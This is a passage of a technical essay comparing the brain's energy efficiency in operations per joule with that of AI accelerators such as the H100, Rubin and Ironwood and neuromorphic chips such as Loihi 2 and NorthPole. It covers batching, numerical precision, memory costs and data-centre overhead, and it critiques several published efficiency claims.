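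The split also depends on what counts as computation and what counts as communication. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) assigned 99.998% of a neuron's energy use to communication and 0.002% to computation. Attwell and Laughlin's rodent budget could support a far larger share for computation, about a third, if it includes the effects of the chemical signal glutamate on the receiving cell. In that budget, spikes use 47% of the energy, glutamate's effects on the receiving cell 34%, maintaining the resting voltage 13% and recycling glutamate 3%.

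Direct measurement is unlikely to settle the question soon. Measuring ATP in the human brain is highly invasive, as Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) explains, and measurements of glucose use or blood flow can't distinguish the energy a cell uses for computing from the energy it uses for communicating.

The 20 W figure is better for comparing the brain with chips because it includes the energy used to move data, as a chip's power figure does. The 0.1 W figure is comparable only to the power used by a chip's arithmetic circuits.

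Counting only the extra 5% or so of energy that the brain uses during a demanding task would also be wrong, because the count of synaptic events includes those that happen at rest.

### An exaflop on 20 watts

The popular claim that the brain performs an exaflop on 20 watts implies 5 × 10^16 operations per joule, ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. Madhavan made the claim in a NIST blog post, *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*.

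When a reader of the post asked what "equivalent" meant and how anyone had measured it, Madhavan cited a list of other researchers' estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study. He put the estimates between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second and called them back-of-the-envelope calculations. The exaflop figure is the highest value in that range. With the lowest, the brain's advantage over the Frontier supercomputer would be a thousandfold instead of a millionfold.

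Sandberg and Bostrom also produced their own figure of 10^18 for the computing needed to emulate a brain as a network of spiking neurons. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes this figure. Carlsmith notes that it seems inconsistent with the method Sandberg and Bostrom used for other levels of detail.

Before the exaflop claim, *You're a Dim Bulb* (Zimmer, 2006) discussed a similar claim by the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen that the brain handles 10^16 synaptic events per second on 10 W, or 10^15 per joule. Even with 10^15 synapses, that rate would require neurons to average 10 spikes per second, several times more than the brain's energy supply could support.

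More recently, Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimated that the brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per joule. They simulated small clusters of model neurons and proposed how such clusters might store and process information. Their figure is a prediction from that proposal, so its accuracy depends on whether the proposal is correct.

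### The cost of simulating a brain

Stiefel and Coggan's *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* makes a much larger claim, that the brain is 2.7 × 10^13 times as efficient as computer chips. They derived this ratio from the power used by the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail.

A supercomputer drawing 270 kilowatts took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons, using about 8 billion joules. Stiefel and Coggan scaled this up to the 10^11 neurons of a human brain and got 2.7 gigawatts for eight hours, or 7.7 × 10^13 joules per simulated second. By their figure, a real brain runs on 12 watts, or 12 joules per second.

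The ratio of those two energies is about 6.5 × 10^12, a quarter of the published figure. The paper mistakenly treats 2.7 gigawatts as 9 × 10^8 times 12 W, when it is 2.25 × 10^8 times. The corrected ratio is still enormous, but a much bigger flaw in the method is that, as with the hurricane, the energy needed to simulate a device does not measure how much computing the device does.

The MOS 6502, the processor in many early home computers, has about 3,500 transistors, runs at about a million cycles per second and draws roughly half a watt. It can add two small numbers in two cycles, so each addition uses about a millionth of a joule.

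Suppose a modern processor that does 10 billion simple operations per joule simulates every transistor in the 6502. If it updates each one twice per cycle, at ten operations per update, one simulated addition takes 140,000 operations and uses 14 millionths of a joule. By Stiefel and Coggan's reasoning, the 6502 is 14 times as efficient as the modern processor. But the modern processor could add the two numbers directly, using one ten-thousandth of the energy the 6502 needs.

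Engineers can take that shortcut because they know what the 6502 is for. Neuroscientists mostly lack this knowledge about the brain. Carlsmith describes a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information. Researchers who do not know which details matter may have to simulate them all, and the computation required then reflects their ignorance as well as the brain's abilities.

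The energy needed to simulate a brain also depends on the simulation's level of detail. *AHaH Computing*, a paper on hardware that adapts as it runs, cites an IBM simulation of a billion neurons that needed 147,456 processors and 2.9 megawatts. Scaling that simulation up to a human cortex running in real time gives just over 7 gigawatts, or 7 billion joules per simulated second. This is about one ten-thousandth of Stiefel and Coggan's figure.

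Sandberg and Bostrom's study for the Future of Humanity Institute describes another simulation that needed relatively little computation. In 2005, Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, taking 50 days to produce one second of activity. If each processor drew 100 W, the run used about 12 billion joules. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that dividing each model neuron into many compartments can multiply the computation required by 1,000 to 10,000.

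At the other extreme, Carlsmith reports that Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, estimated in 2018 that a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. The brain cannot be doing that much computing, because a 20-watt system at body temperature is physically limited to roughly 10^22 operations per second if each erases a bit of information. Stiefel and Coggan's scaled-up simulation also exceeds this limit, as their figures imply about 4 × 10^23 FLOPs for each simulated second.

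Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure and that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but they argue that the machine would still have to do the same amount of computation. They call their ratio a lower bound because the simulation leaves out many processes inside cells. Calling it a lower bound assumes that every process they add to the simulation is computation the brain needs. Adding those processes would make the brain look more efficient without changing anything the brain does.

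*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the simulation-based argument but concedes that the brain's efficiency may remain unknown until someone defines a biological equivalent of the FLOP, which it calls a BioFlop.

### A unit that may not fit the brain

The defensible range, from Carlsmith's estimates, is 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, gives a narrower range of 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15, based on 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second. Sharma says the low end counts only the spikes that cross synapses, but Carlsmith's inputs allow anywhere from 10^13 to 10^15 of these per second. Sharma's range therefore leaves out the estimates least favourable to the brain.

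Better data might not reduce the range to a single number, because "equivalent to the brain" has several meanings. Carlsmith points out that it could mean the computing needed to do the same tasks by any method, in a brain-like way, or with a system that engineers could realistically create. It could also rest on some other analogy with computers. Each meaning could give a different number of operations for the same 20 W.

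The first meaning is best for comparing efficiency. Christiano expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. If so, the way the brain works would be a better guide to the minimum computation those tasks need.

It is also unclear how much information a spike carries. In experiments described in the NIST post, the human visual system responded to an image in as little as 100 milliseconds. That is too fast for every neuron involved to add up a long series of spikes, so the exact timing of a few spikes may carry information. If so, treating each synaptic event as one addition would undercount the computation it performs, and no one knows by how many FLOPs.

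This uncertainty is large enough to change whether the brain or a chip appears more efficient. A chip that performed 10^13 operations per joule would be 20 times as efficient as the brain if the lowest estimate for the brain is right, but the brain would be 500 times as efficient as the chip if the highest is right.

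## How many operations per joule do AI chips achieve?

A chip's operations per joule are much easier to work out than a brain's, because the maker publishes the chip's top speed and rated power. But real workloads rarely run at top speed, and the rated power doesn't include the power used by the rest of the server and the building.

### The H100's data sheet

Nvidia's H100 can do about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule in ordinary use, based on a speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a power draw of up to 700 W. Rahman (2024) gives the same figure in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Nvidia lists twice that speed, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which works out to 2.8 trillion operations per joule. According to a footnote in the H100 datasheet, the higher speed requires sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips parameters that are zero. The shortcut works only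 if half the parameters are zeros in a set pattern, and most language models don't have that pattern.

Chips do far more operations per joule at lower precision. The H100 does 2.8 trillion per joule with 8-bit numbers, again without sparsity. Its standard circuits do about 0.05 trillion, nearly 60 times fewer, with the 64-bit numbers that scientists use.

Announcements of new chips sometimes obscure differences in numerical precision. Google claimed in *Ironwood* (2025) that a group of 9,216 of its new accelerators had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's largest supercomputer. Google was comparing 42.5 exaflops of 8-bit arithmetic with El Capitan's 1.7 exaflops of 64-bit arithmetic.

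### The newest chips

Nvidia's newest GPU in late 2026 is Rubin, which it sells in racks of 72. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists each GPU at 4,000 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 35,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion for 4-bit inference, but that figure relies on sparsity.

Rubin's power draw is less certain. Nvidia assumes 1,800 W per GPU in its performance comparisons, but Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* that the company raised the rating to 2,300 W. Rubin therefore peaks at 15 to 19 trillion 4-bit operations per joule.

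Google's Ironwood chips, which are Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), perform about 4.3 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, based on a power draw of nearly 10 megawatts for 9,216 chips. This figure is slightly stricter than Nvidia's because the 10 megawatts appears to cover the whole linked system, not just the chips.

Google has announced two successors to Ironwood, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, although Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* listed both as "coming soon" in mid-November 2026. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, promises up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. Much of that gain might come from lower precision. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, the 8t's top speed of 12,600 trillion FLOP/s is for 4-bit numbers, while Ironwood's 4,614 trillion is for 8-bit numbers.

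Rubin appears to be roughly twice as efficient per chip as its Nvidia predecessor, the B200. Sharma concludes that it is no more efficient, but seems to overestimate the B200 at about 40 trillion 4-bit operations per joule with sparsity. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit FLOP/s without sparsity. At Sharma's power figure of about 1 kilowatt, that is 9 trillion per joule, or 18 trillion with sparsity.

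### From peak to achieved

No real workload keeps every arithmetic circuit busy, because chips have to wait for data from memory, results from other chips and software to assign the next task. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. The calculations below assume 40%, which is plausible for a well-run training job, but utilisation varies a lot between jobs.

The rest of the data centre also uses power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated this overhead from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which use the same generation of GPU as the B200. For every 100 W that goes to the GPUs, other parts of the servers use 53 W, the network and management computers use 21 W, and cooling and electrical losses add about 70 W. The GPUs therefore get about 40% of the 244 W total.

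The H100's peak of 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule falls to 0.57 trillion at 40% utilisation. Dividing by 2.44 to account for the additional power used by the servers and building leaves 0.23 trillion, about a sixth of the peak. The table repeats this calculation for the newer chips, assuming Rubin draws 1,800 W. The Ironwood row instead starts from the linked system's 10-megawatt power draw and adds only cooling and electrical losses.

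| Chip and precision | Peak, operations per joule | At 40% utilisation | Whole data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 5.7 × 10^11 | 2.3 × 10^11 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 4.6 × 10^11 |
| Ironwood, 8-bit | 4.3 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^12 | 8.9 × 10^11 | 3.6 × 10^11 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 9.7 × 10^12 | 3.9 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
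| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.9 × 10^13 | 7.8 × 10^12 | 3.2 × 10^12 |

These figures may slightly understate the chips' efficiency, since a chip that spends time waiting usually draws less than its rated power. Nvidia also assumes less power per chip. Its product page for the Rubin rack puts 40,000 GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and everything that supports it, while Epoch AI's multiplier would give 4.4 kilowatts.

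Part of the difference comes from Nvidia's power-management software, which shifts power between chips as their needs change. Nvidia says this lets an operator fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. GPUs that share power can't all run at full speed at once, so dividing the site's combined peak speed by 100 megawatts would overstate its efficiency. At 40% utilisation, Nvidia's layout would achieve 5.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, compared with 3.2 trillion in the table.

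Sharma uses 10^12 operations per joule as a typical achieved figure for 2026, which sits comfortably among the 8-bit results.

Chatbots seem to achieve far fewer operations per joule. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message takes roughly 100 trillion calculations and 0.6 Wh, or 2,160 joules. That is about 0.05 trillion operations per joule. The energy figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the chips themselves are more efficient than this. But generating text is also less efficient than training, because the chip has to fetch far more data for each calculation.

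### Arithmetic is cheap and moving numbers is expensive

In a 2014 conference paper that chip designers still quote, Mark Horowitz of Stanford University gave energy figures for a type of chip that was already several years old. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4 picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. Reading 64 bits took about 10 pJ from a small memory on the same chip, about 100 pJ from a larger one, and 1,300 to 2,600 pJ from a separate memory chip, which is several hundred times as much as the multiplication.

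On the H100, fetching a 16-bit number from memory still takes about 360 times as much energy as performing one operation on it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses measured values of 0.52 pJ for one 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ for each bit that arrives from the memory chips beside the processor, which comes to 187 pJ for a 16-bit number.

By the same values, an H100 doing arithmetic at full speed would use about 510 W on the arithmetic alone. Reading from memory at full speed would use another 310 W. Together these exceed the chip's 700 W limit, so it couldn't do both at full speed at the same time.

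Keeping all the parameters on the processor would avoid most of this energy use, but there isn't room. On-chip memory typically uses six transistors per bit. According to Olin-Ammentorp, the H100 has 34 megabytes of on-chip memory in its registers and 50 megabytes in its main cache, compared with 80 gigabytes in the memory chips beside the processor. A model with 20 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 40 gigabytes, nearly 500 times what fits on the processor. Google's TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as the previous generation but still about a hundredth of what such a model would need.

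Chip designers therefore try to use each number many times after fetching it from memory. A TPU passes data through a grid of thousands of arithmetic units. Each unit sends its result directly to the next, so most intermediate results never go back to memory.

### Why fewer bits help

Lower precision saves energy on both arithmetic and fetching numbers from memory. A multiplier circuit multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, much as people do with digits by hand, so a quarter as many bits means roughly a sixteenth as much work. In Horowitz's figures, a 32-bit whole-number multiplication took 3.1 pJ and an 8-bit one took 0.2 pJ. The energy of fetching a number falls in proportion to its length, so fetching a 4-bit parameter from an H100's memory takes about 47 pJ, compared with 187 pJ for a 16-bit one.

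Smaller multipliers also take up less space, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. According to Nvidia's white paper on the H100's design, the chip processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers and stores them in half the space.

Lower precision increases rounding error. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so chips store an extra scaling factor for each small group of numbers. Neural networks tolerate rounding well because each artificial neuron adds up thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel out. Training is more sensitive to rounding than inference because it makes many tiny adjustments that rounding can erase. Developers often keep some of the calculation at higher precision, so the efficiency of a real workload falls between the figures in the table.

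A chip's operations per joule also depend partly on which number formats its designers favoured, given what they expected customers to run. Rubin is nearly nine times as fast as the H100 with 8-bit floating-point numbers, but only about an eighth as fast with 8-bit integers.

For a comparison with the brain, low precision is probably the fairer choice, since a synapse's strength seems to hold only about 4.7 bits.

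### Batching, and why one user is expensive

Batching spreads the energy of fetching a model's parameters over many users, and Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula. If b is the number of users in the batch, the energy per token is about

(mb + k) / b, which is the same as m + k/b.

Here k is the energy used to fetch the parameters once for the whole batch, and m is the additional energy used to process each user's token, mainly for arithmetic.

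For the model with 20 billion 16-bit parameters on an H100, fetching all the parameters takes k = 3.74 joules, using the energy values from Vartziotis and colleagues. The arithmetic takes two operations per parameter, or 40 billion operations, at 0.52 pJ each, so m = 0.021 joules.

| Users in the batch | Energy per token, joules | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.76 | 1.1 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.0 × 10^11 |
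| 100 | 0.058 | 6.9 × 10^11 |

Going from one user to 100 cuts the energy per token by a factor of about 65. At 180 users, the shared energy per token equals the energy used for arithmetic, so adding more users can at most halve the total energy per token.

Serving a single user also leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. The H100's memory can deliver 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so reading the 40 gigabytes needed for each token takes about 12 milliseconds, which limits the model to 84 tokens per second. At that rate, the chip performs 3.4 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak. Keeping the arithmetic circuits fully busy would take a batch of about 300. Rubin needs a batch of about 460 at 4 or 8 bits, because Nvidia increased arithmetic speed more than memory speed.

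The example leaves out the power that the rest of the chip draws while it waits, so it slightly understates the energy needed to serve a single user. It also ignores the intermediate results that a model stores for each user's conversation and rereads for every new token. Users in a batch can't share these results, so long conversations raise m and make batching less helpful.

In the benchmark results Olin-Ammentorp plotted for 12 language models, larger batches also meant longer waits between tokens, so a company that wants fast replies has to give up some efficiency.

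### How fast chips have improved

According to Rahman, the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs has doubled about every two years, or risen roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave that rate in November 2026. The trend is based on peak figures, since most of Epoch AI's data on more than 180 accelerators comes from manufacturers' data sheets.

Judging by Google's figures, gains outside the laboratory have been similar. Vahdat says Google's data centres deliver six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier, a rise of about 43% a year. This is the company's own figure, and it includes improvements to buildings and software as well as chips.

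Efficiency improves more slowly when precision stays the same. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the efficiency of machine-learning GPUs doubled every three years for calculations with 32-bit numbers.

Rubin's efficiency gain over the H100, which came out about four years earlier, depends heavily on numerical precision. A 40% annual rise would multiply efficiency by 3.8 over that time. With 16-bit numbers, Rubin is at most 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. With 8-bit numbers it is up to 3.4 times as efficient, and its 4-bit arithmetic is up to 14 times as efficient as the H100's 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit gain is small partly because Nvidia devoted the chip mainly to shorter formats. But the gains from shortening formats are running out, as there isn't much room below four bits.

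Operations per joule also don't reflect gains from moving data faster. Nvidia expects a Rubin rack to produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack, although peak operations per joule only roughly double from the B200 to Rubin. Faster memory and faster links between chips probably explain much of the rest. The tenfold figure is also a best case, and the comparison may favor Rubin. In a similar comparison for eight-GPU servers, Nvidia allowed the new chip to use sparsity but not the old one.

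### Chips beside the brain

The brain's 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule is based on actual activity, so the comparable figure for a chip is its achieved efficiency. The table compares a chip with the brain alone and a data centre with the whole body, so that the system boundaries match.

| Boundary | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 4-bit | Brain, lowest estimate | Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain, highest estimate |
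|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip alone, or brain alone | 5.7 × 10^11 | 7.8 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Data centre, or whole body | 2.3 × 10^11 | 3.2 × 10^12 | 1 × 10^11 | 1 × 10^13 | 1 × 10^15 |

The H100's efficiency is near the bottom of the range of estimates for the brain, and Rubin's is well inside it. If the lowest estimate is right, a Rubin chip is about 16 times as efficient as the brain. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, it is six times as efficient as Rubin, and on the highest estimate it is more than 600 times as efficient. At the historical rate of improvement, chips would close the sixfold gap in a little over five years and the larger one in about 19, if physical limits don't end the trend first.

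AI chips come closer to the brain when the brain's operations are counted as synaptic events. Most of the 170 accelerators in the survey Olin-Ammentorp used fell below the brain's range of 3.5 to 35 trillion events per joule, and those that reached it mostly used 4-bit or 8-bit numbers. A chip usually needs a multiplication and an addition to imitate one event, and data sheets count those as two operations. At two operations per event, Rubin at 40% utilisation achieves about 3.9 trillion events per joule, just inside the brain's range.

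These results all assume a busy chip with a large batch. When serving a single user, as a brain does, the H100 in the batching example does only about 10 billion operations per joule, roughly a fiftieth of the lowest estimate for the brain. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would raise that to about 40 billion, still less than a tenth of that estimate.

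## Why does the brain need so little power, and can chips copy it?

Unlike a GPU, a brain can serve one user efficiently, because it uses its parameters where they are stored. The strength of a synapse is a physical property of the synapse, and an arriving spike acts on it there. A GPU has to move each parameter from memory to an arithmetic circuit every time it uses it. But the brain needs a separate piece of living tissue for every parameter, and nobody can copy those parameters into another brain.

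### How the brain saves energy

Signals in the brain are rare. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, an average neuron receives about 4,200 spikes a second through 6,000 synapses but fires only once every 1.4 seconds. Inputs that encourage firing and inputs that discourage it nearly cancel, so few combinations push the neuron over its threshold. A synapse does almost no work when it receives no spike, but the cell still uses energy to maintain its resting voltage. Because signals are rare, most of the hardware is idle at any moment, which would be an expensive way to use silicon.

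The brain's voltages are low as well. A neuron rests at 0.06 to 0.07 volts, and a spike changes that by about 0.1 volts. Chips run at roughly 0.7 volts or more. The energy needed to charge a wire or a membrane rises with the square of the voltage, so charging the same wire to 0.7 volts takes 49 times as much energy as charging it to 0.1 volts. But weak signals are easily lost in noise, and a chip running at 0.1 volts could barely switch its transistors off, because at room temperature a change of 0.1 volts alters an ordinary transistor's current by less than a factor of 50.

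Neurons are also slow. They fire at most about a thousand times a second, while a chip's clock ticks more than a billion times. A circuit that runs a million times slower draws about a million times less power, but this doesn't by itself save any energy per operation, because the work takes a million times longer. Slowness helps indirectly by making low voltages workable. The brain makes up for its slow neurons with enormous numbers of synapses working at once. A chip company can't easily do the same because, as Olin-Ammentorp points out, a processor is an expensive investment that has to pay for itself through high throughput.

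Finally, much of the brain's arithmetic is analog. Currents flowing into a neuron add up on its membrane with no adding circuit. This takes little energy if a few bits of precision are enough, but the energy needed rises steeply after that. Where random noise limits precision, each extra bit requires halving the noise, which takes about four times the energy, just as averaging four measurements halves the error of one. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore takes about 256 times the energy, compared with about four times for a digital multiplier. Analog errors also build up from one stage to the next, which the brain limits by sending all-or-nothing spikes over long distances.

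These features depend on one another. The brain can use low voltages because its signals need few bits, and it can use slow parts because it has so many of them. An engineer who copies only one feature may get little of the benefit.

### How much synapses can store

If each synapse holds 4.7 bits, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses can store between 59 and 590 terabytes. That is 200 to 2,000 times more than the 288 gigabytes of the largest memory among the 170 accelerators in Olin-Ammentorp's survey. A data centre can make up the difference by using many accelerators. Three racks with 72 such accelerators each would hold slightly more than the low estimate.

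The estimate is of the brain's storage capacity, not of how much a person knows, and many synapses may store the same information. It is based only on the number of distinguishable sizes a synapse can have. Other properties that vary between synapses, such as how reliably each one releases its chemicals, could add to the capacity. Even the low estimate is more than 100 times the 500 gigabytes needed to store a language model with a trillion 4-bit parameters.

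### Loihi 2 and chips that compute with events

Neuromorphic chips borrow features of the brain's design. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 small cores, each with its own memory. The cores send messages to one another only when there is something to send. Intel's largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, went into service at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Hala Point has 1,152 chips and 1.15 billion artificial neurons.

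A Chinese system called Darwin Monkey has over two billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, and draws about 2,000 W. That is about 50 million synapses per watt, while the brain has at least 5 trillion per watt. This gives an idea of the gap between silicon and the brain, though it somewhat understates the machine's efficiency because electronic synapses can work much faster than living ones.

The first modern language model on such hardware was small, with 370 million parameters. Nearly all of them were restricted to three values, so that additions and subtractions replaced most multiplications. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who adapted the model in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, estimated that Loihi 2 would use 0.405 joules for each token it generated. Ordinary language models of about the same size used roughly twice as much energy on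 the main baseline, Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for robots and similar devices.

Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, went further and made the model's signals rarer. They retrained it so that small values passing between its layers became zero and the hardware could skip about 80% of the arithmetic. They projected its energy use at 75 mJ per token from a formula and the earlier Loihi 2 results, without running the new model on the chip.

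| Energy per token, mJ | Generating text | Reading a 500-token prompt | Reading an 8,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, original model | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Loihi 2, sparse model (projected) | 75 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Jetson, Qwen2 with 500 million parameters | 785 to 912 | 17.9 | 4.4 |
| H100, original model | 9,900 to 10,100 | 6.1 | 1.4 |

The H100 did poorly at generating text mainly because it was serving one request at a time, with a model far too small for it. Its memory can deliver the model's 370 million 16-bit parameters about 4,500 times a second, but the chip produced only 13 tokens a second. By the energy values in the previous section, fetching the parameters should take about 70 mJ per token, so nearly all of the 10,000 mJ per token went on keeping a mostly idle chip running. When the H100 read a long prompt, it could process many tokens together, and it used less than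 half as much energy per token as Loihi 2 did with the same model.

Richter and colleagues' headline figure, a 16-fold energy saving over a small GPU, is for a 500-token prompt. With 8,000 tokens, the saving is fourfold. Their projection assumes that Loihi 2 draws nearly constant power, about 17 W for both versions of the model, so the saving would come from finishing sooner rather than from idle parts using less energy, the advantage designers usually cite for event-driven chips.

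The small GPU used twice the energy per token, but it ran a noticeably better model, Qwen2. On six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33%, Qwen2 averaged 51.1%, compared with 39.6% for the original model.

Later papers report larger gains. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a deployment on several Loihi 2 chips used up to 10 times less energy than small GPUs. *SpikeMLLM* (2026) reports that a spiking language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, run on an accelerator built from reconfigurable circuits, was 19.8 times as energy-efficient as a GPU baseline. All of these models are far smaller than the large models run in data centres.

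### NorthPole and memory beside the arithmetic

IBM's NorthPole chip copies the brain only in keeping memory close to computation. It spreads its memory among 256 cores so that parameters stay near the circuits that use them, but it does ordinary digital arithmetic with 2-, 4- or 8-bit numbers and sends no spikes.

In image recognition, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, according to the trade publication The Next Platform. This comparison mostly isolates the effect of the design, because the two chips have similar numbers of transistors and came from similar manufacturing processes. On such tasks, it is up to five times as efficient as the newer H100.

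In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (2024), Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards. The cards produced 28,356 tokens a second using 672 W, or 42 tokens per joule. How this compares with GPU efficiency depends on which GPU is used for the comparison.

| GPU and number of requests at once | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's advantage |
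|---|---|---|
| H100, 1 request | 0.58 | 73 times |
| H100, 16 requests | 4.8 | 9 times |
| A100, 64 requests | 8.0 | 5 times |
| L4, 64 requests | 19 | 2.2 times |

The 73-fold figure in the paper's summary compares NorthPole serving 28 requests with an H100 serving one. Appuswamy and colleagues also couldn't measure each GPU's power at different batch sizes, so they used one fixed power value per card, which they admit may understate the GPUs' efficiency.

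The 2.2-fold figure understates NorthPole's advantage in other ways. The L4, a low-power Nvidia GPU, was made with a much newer process. GPUs also have to trade speed for each user against efficiency, while NorthPole achieved both. At that batch size, the L4 took 46 milliseconds between tokens and NorthPole took 1.

The tradeoff is that each NorthPole chip holds only 224 megabytes, so even modest models need many chips. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needed 84 cards to run a model with 8 billion parameters. The system, including servers, drew 10 kilowatts and generated 10,341 tokens a second. That is about 1 joule per token, 40 times as much as in the earlier demonstration with a 3-billion-parameter model.

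Part of the increase comes from counting the servers and fans around the cards. The cards typically draw less than 55 W each, so this other equipment accounted for more than half of the power. The rest of the increase comes from using far more cards to produce fewer tokens. The memory left for users' conversations allowed only 28 requests at once in a chain of more than 80 cards, so most of the cards must have been idle at any moment. DeBole and colleagues did not compare the system with a GPU running the same model.

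A model with 120 billion parameters would need 440 cards in two racks. At 4 bits each, its parameters take up 60 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single H100.

### Analog memory that multiplies

Analog in-memory chips copy the synapse more literally. They store each parameter as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory cell. When the chip applies a voltage to the cell, the current equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The circuit thus performs the multiplications and additions that take up most of a neural network's running time, without moving the parameters.

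Olin-Ammentorp thinks this could make each operation use orders of magnitude less energy than digital arithmetic, but that saving has not been measured. Most of these chips must convert their inputs from digital to analog and their outputs back to digital, which uses a lot of energy. Meanwhile, digital operations have come to use much less energy as designers moved to 4- and 8-bit numbers, the precision at which analog was supposed to have its advantage. Olin-Ammentorp concludes that analog chips will succeed only if they avoid most conversions or reduce the energy each one uses, perhaps by representing a number by the timing of a pulse instead of its height.

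Manufacturing is another obstacle. Researchers have shown separately that memory cells can hold several bits, survive many rewrites and keep their values for years, but combining all three properties in one commercial-scale chip has proved difficult.

### Why the gains often shrink

A small but unusually careful study shows how much a chip's energy advantage can depend on the method of comparison. *NAVIR* (Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads lips and listens to speech so that workers can command a robot in a noisy factory. It runs on Akida, a commercial neuromorphic chip from the Australian company BrainChip. In measurements, lip-reading on Akida used about 5 times less energy than on the processor of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and over 100 times less than on a laptop GPU. A theoretical estimate based on counting operations gave a spiking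 network a 13-fold advantage over a conventional one.

Such estimates on paper are common in research on spiking networks. They add up the energy of the additions and multiplications but usually leave out the energy of reading the parameters from memory. Reading a number from memory can take many times as much energy as multiplying it, so replacing multiplications with lower-energy additions barely changes the total if the memory traffic stays the same.

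The count also leaves out the power the hardware draws just by being switched on. The Akida chip alone draws 911 milliwatts when idle, according to an earlier study that Delimpasis and colleagues cite. Their whole device, including the Raspberry Pi that hosts the chip, drew roughly 4 to 5 watts.

Neuromorphic chips suit small tasks because the whole network fits in their own memory. They can save a useful amount of power when such a task runs on a device that must always be on. Speck, which combines a neuromorphic processor with a camera whose pixels respond only to change, runs typical vision tasks on 0.7 to 15 milliwatts. Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to take jobs like these and work alongside GPUs, not replace them.

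Software is the remaining difficulty. Developers have spent years fitting neural networks to GPUs, which fetch numbers in long blocks and perform the same step on many of them at once. Richter and colleagues explain that GPUs can't easily skip zeros scattered at random through a calculation, so a brain-like network gains little on them. Running today's models on brain-like chips is also hard. Akida can't run attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each token to earlier ones, so today's leading models won't run on it without a redesign. Even NorthPole's 8-billion-parameter model needed up to two weeks of further training on eight H100s to recover the accuracy it lost when its numbers were stored with fewer bits.

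### Cheaper arithmetic or better memory?

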